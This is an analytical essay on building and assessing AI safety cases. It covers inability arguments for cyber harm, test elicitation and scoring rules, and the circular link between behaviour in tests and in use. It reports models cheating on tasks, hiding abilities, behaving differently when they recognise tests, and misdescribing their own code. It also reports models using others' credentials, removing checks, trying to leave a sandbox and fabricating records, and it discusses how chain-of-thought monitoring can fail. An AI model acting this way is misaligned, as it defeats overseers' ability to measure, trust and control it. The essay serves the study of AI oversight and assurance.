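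For each method, Graydon and Holloway recorded what the inventors claimed and how they supported it. They then tried to reproduce the inventors' example and to find a small change to it that produced an implausible result. Staying close to the original example made it harder for the inventors to object that Graydon and Holloway had misapplied the method.

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten of the twelve methods and found counterexamples for nine. Only two of the twelve had undergone any empirical assessment. Most of the inventors had just presented an example whose result looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

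One counterexample is an argument that a system was safe because its makers had eliminated two hazards. The argument depended on the warranting fact that the list of hazards was complete. With 85 per cent confidence in that fact, the method gave 89.5 per cent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the first figure to 0.01 per cent, the confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent.

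In another type of counterexample, nineteen of an argument's twenty subclaims are almost certain and one is very doubtful. Many methods give high confidence in the conclusion because they average confidence across the subclaims or do something similar.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, so if the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete, the confidence in safety falls to almost nothing. They also check the logic first, and reviewers would reject a very doubtful subclaim before anyone calculated an average.

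The reply works for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose reviewers accept nineteen subclaims at 99 per cent and one at 70 per cent. The average is 97.6 per cent, although the probability that all twenty are true is at most 70 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors should notice the weaker subclaim among the figures and investigate it. They also keep the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, because a weak subclaim strongly affects both.

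Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not show that engineers would judge better without numbers, because a method that sometimes fails may still be better on average than unaided judgement. They say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish whether it is. Bloomfield and Rushby mention historical examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Managers of the Challenger space shuttle relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

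*Certus* (2025) proposes a language in which assessors express confidence with *fuzzy sets*, which allow a value to belong to a category such as "high" to some degree. For each step in the argument, assessors choose a rule for deriving confidence in the higher claim from confidence in the claims beneath it. They may also assign confidence directly to a higher claim and ignore the argument beneath it. *Certus* discourages this because the result may no longer reflect observations of the system, but accepts that it can be practical in large arguments.

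*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* divides each assessment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This lets assessors distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from a claim with no evidence, even if they would bet on either at even odds. The distinction is useful for warranting facts that nobody has investigated. However, the paper illustrates its approach with a simple example, and Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that a plausible example does not show a method is reliable.

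Even a rough figure can help with a decision if it is combined with an estimate of what happens when the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. Suppose the argument for the braking controller, if correct, shows that there will be 10 dangerous failures per billion hours of driving. The engineers are 92 per cent confident in it, and without it they would expect 1,000 failures. The formula gives 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 1,000, or about 89 failures, of which 80 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the controller twice as good, so that the argument shows only 5 failures, would reduce the total to about 85. Halving the doubt about the argument would reduce it to about 50.

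## A chain of inferences in an AI safety case

To halve the doubt about an argument, engineers first have to find out which premises the doubt comes from. A good example to examine for AI models is the *inability argument*, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood reason for trusting a model, and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly.

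Without its details, the argument is a chain:

1. To cause serious harm through cyber attacks, the model would need certain abilities (the *harm premise*).
2. If it had those abilities, it could score above a set level on the test tasks (the *task premise*).
3. If it could score above that level, the testers would have got it to do so (the *elicitation premise*).
4. It scored below that level (the *score premise*).
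5. Therefore, it lacks the abilities and can't cause the harm.

The argument is valid. If the testers would have brought out a high score from a model capable of one, but saw only a low score, the model can't reach the threshold. If it can't reach the threshold, it lacks the abilities, and without them it can't cause the harm.

Only the score premise reports an observation. The harm, task and elicitation premises are warranting facts, and developers can't defend any of them in such a strict form. The versions they might be able to defend are weaker:

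| Premise | Warranting fact that developers might defend | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious attacks generally need at least the abilities that the easiest attacks need | Nearly deductive |
| Task | Models with those abilities usually do well on tasks like these | Plainly inductive |
| Elicitation | No known method would bring out a much better performance | Nearly deductive for attackers who use known methods |
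| Score | The testers marked the results correctly | Deductive |

### From the harm to the test tasks

Goemans and colleagues describe a harm by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model would be dangerous if it made this person as effective as a more skilled "cybersecurity apprentice".

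Developers can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so they test the easiest ones. If the model can't help with those, Goemans and colleagues think other combinations are unlikely to cause great concern. This assumes that a model that fails at attacks that are easy for people will also fail at harder ones.

It also assumes that a model adds to the danger only by making attackers more skilled. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks for further research. But a model that writes fraudulent emails no better than an ordinary criminal might still write a million of them in a day. Unless developers deal with scale separately, there are too many exceptions for "generally" to cover, and the step from abilities to harm is plainly inductive.

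The test tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, where the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Software can mark them because the solver either finds the text or doesn't. Goemans and colleagues propose one set of challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Under their proposal, the model must score lower than an apprentice.

A model can have a dangerous ability despite a low total score. Suppose an apprentice solves 12 of 40 challenges, a few of each type. A model solves only 8, but these include every challenge about one common type of flaw. The model scores below the threshold, but it could still be very useful to an attacker, who needs only one way in. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that total scores may miss some real-world capability. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt testers to choose tasks the model does badly.

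Developers can support the task premise with experiments in which non-experts attempt the challenges with the model's help. But if the volunteers try less hard than real attackers would, the model will look less useful than it is. The inference from these experiments to a real attack therefore needs a substantial qualification.

### Drawing out the best performance

A model can score below its real ability because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring that ability out, or because it deliberately did badly, perhaps after recognising that it was being tested. To rule out insufficient effort, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that lets it work through many steps, and train it further on similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues want them to continue until extra effort brings little improvement.

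This work can show that no *known* method would bring out much more. That makes the step nearly deductive for a non-expert attacker, who will probably use known methods. The step is weaker for a government's hackers, who may have a private collection of security flaws on which to train the model. Someone may also discover a better method after the model's release.

Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the permitted score cautiously low to allow for such improvements. Buhl and colleagues include a similar margin in their sketch of a safety case. The margin covers a year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and some further training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. With a margin, developers only have to claim that nobody will get much better performance from the model within the year, rather than that they found its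 best performance themselves.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

The chain covers only conventional attacks. Goemans and colleagues divide all cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. This step is purely deductive because "novel" here just means "not conventional", so every attack must be one or the other.

Testers can't write tasks for attacks that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and, if necessary, withdraw the model. This part of the case is no longer about inability, because a model can have dangerous abilities even if the developer can withdraw it quickly.

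Feakins and colleagues criticise the template here for putting evidence directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument to connect them. They are right that an argument is missing, since evidence of good monitoring doesn't imply that there is no risk.

Barrett and colleagues had already sketched an argument that could fill this gap. They combine the claim that the developer would withdraw a dangerous model within a week with the claim that a novel attack would do less than a billion dollars of damage in that time. The support for the damage claim is that no novel attack in the past did more damage in the week after its discovery. (They invented these details as an illustration.)

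This inference resembles Norton's example of predicting snowy winters from past ones, a prediction that works only if the climate is stable. Here the warranting fact would be that attacks made with AI do no more damage in a week than earlier attacks did. A developer can hardly assume this, because the safety case is meant to find out whether AI makes attacks worse.

### Putting a figure on the chain

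Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to assess how much confidence such an argument deserves. They call an argument logically sound if all its deductive steps are valid and all its inductive steps exceed a preset threshold of probability or credibility. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, want developers to avoid inductive steps wherever possible.

The difference affects the task premise. Under Barrett and colleagues' definition, developers could argue that models with the abilities usually do well on the tasks, and judge that "usually" is strong enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would want developers to claim that any model with the abilities would exceed the set level, and then support that claim with evidence. Barrett and colleagues move closer to this view later in their paper, where they apply the threshold only to claims that rest directly on evidence.

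If the harm, task and elicitation steps each just reach 95 per cent confidence, the doubt about the whole argument could be 15 per cent, because the doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues also found no guidance in Assurance 2.0 on where to set the threshold, and suppose that it must depend on the system and the danger.

To estimate probabilities, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They had no human experts, so they used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave each copy a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together.

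Barrett and colleagues first tried this panel on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. On those questions, its probabilities matched the actual frequency of events better than forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting community, did. They then asked for the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
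| Attackers have private data that make the tests misleading | 73% |
| Novel attacks do harm faster than monitoring can respond | 71% |
| Serious attack methods remain secret | 69% |
| Total scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Testers choose tasks under commercial pressure | 66% |
| Testers can't see how others have improved similar models | 62% |
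| The model schemes and hides its abilities even after extra training | 19% |

If the defeaters were independent and these figures were correct, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters before finishing a real safety case.

When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied little, which they regard as an advantage over human judgement. But fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that 70 per cent is closer to the truth than 30. The trial on forecasting questions supports the estimates only if skill at predicting public events carries over to judging defeaters in a safety case, which is another task premise.

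The combined probability of 22 per cent for withdrawing a dangerous model within a week also left out the side-claim that no time would be lost between detecting an attack, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. With 80 per cent confidence in that claim, the probability falls to about 17 per cent.

That part of the argument has seven elements, counting the evidence and the side-claims. To be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each element, whether the developer multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve. One element, for example, depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable model, and the complete safety case is many times larger.

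They suggest that the results may be so low partly because both calculations assume the claims are independent. Multiplying the probabilities does assume this, but adding up the doubts does not. A developer who wants to justify a higher figure therefore has to show how the doubts overlap. Both calculations also penalise thoroughness, since each additional claim with any doubt lowers the result, even if it only states an assumption the argument already relied on.

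Better estimates wouldn't solve the problem of novel attacks. If developers accept some remaining doubt about whether monitoring will catch a new attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the risk. But they introduced monitoring because they couldn't foresee such attacks, so they have little basis for an assessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might put more emphasis on resilience and argue that the system and the people around it could cope with surprises.

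They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than for judging the whole case. For example, they rank defeaters by adding the probability that a defeater holds to the confidence gained by refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. Evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. The developer should investigate it before evidence that managers ignore shutdown rules, which scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85.

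Even this ranking needs care, because the probabilities are about ten times as large as the gains in confidence and so largely determine the order. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to check how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each factor.

Barrett and colleagues also propose changing the top claim. Instead of claiming that the model poses no unacceptable risk, a developer could claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. This weaker claim may be easier to support, and the developer can argue for the percentage from facts about the system instead of applying one general formula to every argument. They did not test how well this would work.

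### How a scoring rule can decide the result

According to Barrett and colleagues, the premise that a model scored below an apprentice follows deductively from the test results, so confidence in it can be set at 1. A measurement from June 2026 shows that this reasoning can leave out a lot.

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a person would need to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long a model can keep running.

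METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes tried to pass by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

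According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge GPT-5.6's capabilities, it also looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI.

An invented example shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose a model passes nearly all tasks that take a person four hours. On twenty tasks that take sixteen hours, it passes six without cheating, fails six and cheats on eight. If the testers count cheating as failure, it passes 6 of 20, and its time horizon is below sixteen hours. If they count cheating as success, it passes 14 of 20, and its horizon is above sixteen hours. If they leave out the eight attempts, it passes 6 of 12, and its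 horizon is exactly sixteen hours, though the estimate rests on fewer results. METR also had this problem, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

Under each rule, testers need a further fact to justify any inference about ability. To treat a cheating attempt as a sign of inability, they have to assume that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it might have cheated because cheating was quicker. To treat the attempt as a sign of ability, they have to assume that a model that can pass by cheating could also have passed honestly, and that assumption is no more secure.

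METR's usual rule gives the lowest estimate of the three. That makes it cautious if the aim is to avoid crediting a model with abilities it hasn't shown, but the least cautious for an inability argument. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below that level under the usual rule, but above it under either of the others. The deduction from the score to the conclusion would be valid in each case.

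METR's measurement did not test the cyber harms in the template, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol could help an attacker. But testers of cyber abilities face the same choice, and it may be harder for them, because a model that finds an unintended way through an exercise has not solved the challenge, yet attackers also find unintended ways into computer systems.

### When the tests reject correct answers

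Marking can go wrong even if the model is honest. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to measure how well models can write software without help. OpenAI published it in 2024 and tracks such abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems are 27.6 per cent of the whole set, which therefore has 500. A model whose correct solutions all failed these tests would score about 16 percentage points too low.

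OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make their scores too high. In an inability argument, this error makes a model look more dangerous than it is and at worst leads to unnecessary precautions, while tests that reject correct solutions make the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI recommended another set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and warns that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases".

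Testers can check for such faults by submitting solutions they know are correct. This is the reverse of planting a known fault to see whether an oracle reports it. Testers need several correct solutions, because a test may accept the one its writer had in mind and reject others that work just as well. The check is hardest to do for problems at the limit of a model's ability, where it matters most, because few people can write several correct solutions to them.

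### Other kinds of reasoning

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes templates that combine deductive and inductive reasoning with three other kinds. Statistical reasoning goes from a sample to a larger population, analogical reasoning from one case to a similar one, and abductive reasoning from facts to their best explanation. All three are inductive in the broad sense that Norton and Rushby use.

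The paper gives several reasons why deduction plays a smaller role for AI than for older technologies. An aircraft's designers decide in advance what each part should do, whereas an AI developer discovers many of a model's abilities only after training it. AI applications also often use another company's model, which may change without notice. The cyber chain therefore needs the easily overlooked premise that the model people use is the one the testers tested.

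Testers also often have no agreed correct answer to compare a model with, so they may be able to show only that it is no worse than the people or the system it replaces. According to the paper, such comparisons weaken the deductive foundation of a safety argument.

This doesn't have to change the form of the argument. A developer can still deduce that a model is acceptable from the premises that it is no worse than existing practice and that existing practice is acceptable. But as the paper points out, perhaps nobody has ever certified existing practice as safe. The weakness is then in a premise, which the developer would at least have to state in a deductive argument. The paper argues convincingly that AI developers have weaker evidence than aircraft designers, but this doesn't show that they need a different kind of inference.

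### Tests after the event

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests at release, and this objection applies directly to the cyber chain. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made good decisions throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that people who recommend safety cases for AI cite the method's record in industries such as nuclear power. If AI developers borrow the name and the diagrams but leave out most of the method, that record is no longer a reason to trust the result. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by listing hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

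Their own example concerns a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns about these subjects from its training data, which contains too much text about them for developers to remove it all. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and then state how much risk remains.

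Earlier papers answer some of this criticism. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept, and say that decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model, need assurance too. Buhl and colleagues note that developers in some settings start the safety case before building the system and update it afterwards. Both groups therefore knew about the wider method, but neither paper supplies the missing parts of the cyber argument.

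Evidence from development could strengthen that argument by supporting its conclusion without the elicitation premise, which more testing can't do. For example, if a developer removed most material about computer attacks from the training data, that would be a reason to expect low ability even if the testers had failed to draw out the model's best performance.

But it would need its own warranting fact, namely that a model trained without such material generally can't derive the methods from its training in programming. AI developers know much less about how training affects a model's abilities than aircraft engineers know, from long experience, about how a wing's design affects its behaviour. For now, an argument from design may therefore be no stronger than one from tests.

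### Whether current models still allow the argument

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do. Tests more naturally give a lower limit, since a success shows that the model can do a task, while a failure may have causes other than inability.

The upper limit was easier to defend for earlier models. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating outside anyone's control. METR had already found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create those risks, and it saw no important change in the new model's design or training. The argument did not depend on the exact score, because even the top of the range was below six hours. METR could not give a comparable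 upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Low scores also become weaker evidence as models improve, even if the tests stay equally good. Suppose a model with the dangerous abilities has a 90 per cent chance of being able to do the test tasks, and the testers have a 90 per cent chance of drawing that performance out. The tests then catch 81 per cent of dangerous models and miss 19 per cent. If models without the abilities always score low, Bayes' rule gives these results:

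| Probability of dangerous abilities before the tests | Probability after low scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 63% |

When nobody expected models to have such abilities, low scores confirmed what people already had good reason to believe. But if a model's immediate predecessor was clearly dangerous, the same scores should mainly make the developer suspect the tests.

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments for their current systems. Barrett and colleagues still thought in early 2025 that such an argument might be adequate, but expected developers to need other arguments as models became more capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in 2026, it emphasised its "most robust safeguards to date", designed to resist determined misuse. This doesn't prove that an inability argument would have failed, because a developer might add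 safeguards to a harmless model as a precaution. But a developer who relies on safeguards is no longer arguing that the model would be safe without them.

Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models, and for harms that are still well beyond the strongest ones. They are now hard to defend for cyber attacks by people using the strongest models. The alternative, which Goemans and colleagues call a *control* argument, claims that the model can't cause the harm while its safeguards are in place. Developers usually support it by hiring people to attack the safeguards. The chain of inferences then has the same form as in an inability argument. If criminals could get past the safeguards, the hired attackers would have done so, and they didn't. That conditional is another elicitation premise, but it concerns people's skill and persistence as well as the model's abilities.

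## Claims that depend on each other in safety cases

The argument about cyber attacks runs in one direction, from test scores to a claim about harm. In Norton's arches, two claims support each other. An engineer who drew such a pair in a safety case would break the rules of the notation.

Safety cases are usually written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). In both, a safety case is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the same box. Two claims may share a subclaim, so the fact that two controllers run the same software needs only one box. But if claim A supports claim B, then B can't support A, even indirectly.

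One reason is that an argument has to reach evidence eventually, which a circular argument never does. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) advises breaking arguments down "until supported by evidence". It comes from the Assurance Case Working Group, the engineers who maintain the GSN standard, which is part of a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

A loop would also prevent reviewers from working out how far to trust the conclusion. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as summarised in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), confidence in a conclusion depends on whether the inference is valid and on confidence in the premises. In a loop, reviewers would need each figure before they could calculate the other. Adding up the doubts doesn't help. If A and B each follow from the other together with evidence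 that is certain, the rule tells us only that

doubt(A) ≤ doubt(B) and doubt(B) ≤ doubt(A).

Both statements are true if the doubts are 1 per cent, and also if they are 100 per cent.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) classifies the logical mistakes that can undermine a claim of safety. Safety reviewers look for circular arguments, among other flaws, and other researchers have proposed software that would point them out during a review. Such software can follow the arrows in a diagram, but an argument can also be circular because of how its claims are worded. Suppose the carmaker's engineers claim that the controller is safe because they have dealt with every hazard, and they count a hazard as dealt with once the controller is safe despite it. The diagram has no loop, but nobody could establish that every hazard has been dealt with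 without first establishing that the controller is safe.

### Recording agreement as evidence

Engineers can keep the useful part of mutual support by treating the agreement between two results as a piece of evidence. Suppose the braking controller gets the car's speed from sensors on the front wheels and, separately, from sensors on the rear wheels. It would be circular to argue that the front sensors are accurate because they match the rear ones, and that the rear ones are accurate because they match the front ones. The engineers can write this instead:

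1. In 10,000 measurements, the front and rear speeds never differed by more than 1 per cent.
2. If either speed had been wrong by more than 2 per cent, the two would have differed by more than 1 per cent at least once.
3. Therefore, neither speed was wrong by more than 2 per cent.

This deduction has no loop. Its second line has to cover the case in which both speeds are wrong, and a reviewer can challenge it there. If the software calculates both speeds from one stored tyre size, and somebody fits tyres that are 5 per cent smaller, both speeds will be about 5 per cent too high and will match perfectly. The engineers could check both speeds against a satellite receiver, which doesn't depend on the tyres. The second line is a strict version of the low x in the card game, because it rules out agreement between two wrong results.

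Engineers can write down one of Norton's pairs by putting his evidence E under the claim "A if and only if B" and some outside evidence under B. The two claims together entail A. All the arrows point the same way, and a reviewer can see at once if the outside evidence is missing.

The SCSC guidance also allows something like inductive debt. The working group uses the term "aspirational claims" for claims that have no evidence yet but show how the engineers plan to complete the argument. An argument that relies on them may be valid, but the group doesn't call the case sound until they are supported. It also warns that such claims must not become "self-fulfilling prophecies", and wants engineers to look for evidence against them as well as for them. The warning also applies to Norton's scaffolding, since people who have built on a supposition would like it to be true.

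Claims can also depend on each other in a different way while a system is being developed. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, write that claims and evidence about one aspect of an AI system's safety can refine those about another. In their example, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, and the results may lead doctors to describe the risk more precisely. The argument doesn't have to be circular just because the development process is iterative, since the claim about the second version of the model rests on tests of that version, even if developers designed those tests with the first version in mind.

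### Good behaviour and behaviour in tests

AI developers face a dependence that is harder to remove. They test how a model behaves because they want to know how it will behave in use. Let E be the fact that the model behaved well in its tests, and consider two claims:

- A: the model behaves in use as it does in tests.
- B: the model behaves well in use.

E and A together entail B. E and B together entail A, because a model that behaves well in both settings behaves the same in both. This is Norton's pattern, and E alone establishes only that A is true if and only if B is.

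If both claims are false, the model misbehaves in use and behaves differently in tests. If we count behaviour only as good or bad, it must then behave well in tests, so we see the same evidence as we would if both claims were true. In the card game, this corresponds to a bell that always rings for two black cards.

Suppose a developer starts out 70 per cent confident in B. The table shows how that confidence changes when the model passes its tests, if A and B are independent:

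| Probability that the model behaves in use as in tests (A) | Probability that it behaves well in use (B) after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |

The general formula is P(B | E) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B before the tests. If A is equally likely to be true or false, the developer learns nothing about B from a pass. If A is probably false, a pass lowers confidence in B, because a model that behaves well in use would probably have done badly in the tests.

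The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. Developers train models with graders that reward good results, and a model may learn to behave well only where something looks like a grader. Models that misbehave in use would then often behave well in tests, and a pass would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

The developer therefore needs evidence for A that doesn't come from the same tests. It could ask the model whether it behaves differently in tests, or read its *chain of thought*, the text in which the model works through a task. But the developer can rely on a reassuring report only if the model reports honestly, which is part of behaving well. B then warrants the inference from the report to A, while A warrants the inference from the tests to B. A model that misbehaves in use and hides this in tests would probably also give reassuring reports, so its reports would look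 like those of a well-behaved model. Vogel's driver had the same problem when she checked her fuel gauge against its own readings.

If a model writes that a task looks like a test, it has very probably noticed something in the task, whether or not it is honest in general. A denial or silence is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

Anthropic considered this difficulty in 2024, when it sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model. The model's developers could not rule out that it was able to underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring. They might have circumstantial reasons to think it wasn't deceptive, but these would not amount to a simple argument.

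### How often models recognise tests

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that some models search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reason about what the grader wants. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour. The summary of his talk puts the rate of test recognition at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results.)

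According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), models' awareness of being in a test had influenced the results of alignment tests by March 2026. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in tests than in use, although the usual fear is the reverse. They tested whether a model respects a warning it meets during a long task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs,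 and mistakenly wrote the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

Models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent. It was 61.3 per cent in attempts where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent where the model took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. Under that mistaken reading, ignoring the warning would seem to be the right answer.

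These figures show only that the guess and the behaviour are correlated. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. This is much better evidence that the guess affects the behaviour. The comparison with real use is weaker because the test situations only approximately match the real ones.

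A model can fail a test because it misunderstood it, so a failure is weaker evidence of bad behaviour in use than it appears. Suppose a model that behaves well in use passes a given attempt 46 per cent of the time. A pass is then evidence of good behaviour only if a model that misbehaves in use would pass less often.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model can also behave better when told it is being tested, which is the change people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in a *honeypot*, an artificial situation that tempts it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from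 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative, and this comparison used only one line in one honeypot. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt A for this model, at least in situations like that one.

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's wider set of honeypots. Its cheating rate averaged about 10 per cent across the set, compared with about 30 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But it did cheat in a programming task that peralice used as a control, which had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. A developer who had seen only the honeypot results might have concluded that training had nearly eliminated cheating.

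peralice also came close to accepting the model's own account of its behaviour. When the automatic graders first marked some of its solutions as cheating, its explanations made the graders look faulty. The code showed that the solutions used different numbers from those the model had described, and that the difference mattered. The code settled the question because peralice could read it without relying on the model's honesty.

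### Checks that don't rely on the model's word

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Researchers identified *features*, patterns of internal activity, that had become stronger during alignment training. Several related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of these, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

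If the model's good behaviour had not depended on recognising tests, suppressing that recognition would probably have made little difference. The experiment therefore provides evidence about A without relying on the model's reports. It depends on its own warranting fact, that suppressing these features doesn't damage the model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing unrelated features equally strongly and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

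Another approach is to study how models behave in real use. OpenAI considers this evidence less vulnerable to models recognizing that they are being tested, but points out that outside researchers usually can't get it because the conversations are private. The situations that worry developers most are also rare in real use, and a model that misbehaves in one may already have done harm. Developers can rebuild real conversations as tests, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

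OpenAI also finds that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, so a setting that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next. A developer who has established A for one model therefore needs new inductive evidence for A before using it in the next model's safety case.

The chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. OpenAI uses the term to mean how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers measured how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor.

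Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. A model with something to hide would then be increasingly likely to produce an innocent-looking chain of thought, so such a chain of thought would be weaker evidence that a model has nothing to hide.

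### AI systems as auditors and raters

Developers now use AI systems to produce some of the evidence about other AI systems. Infobae describes auditing agents at OpenAI that receive a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

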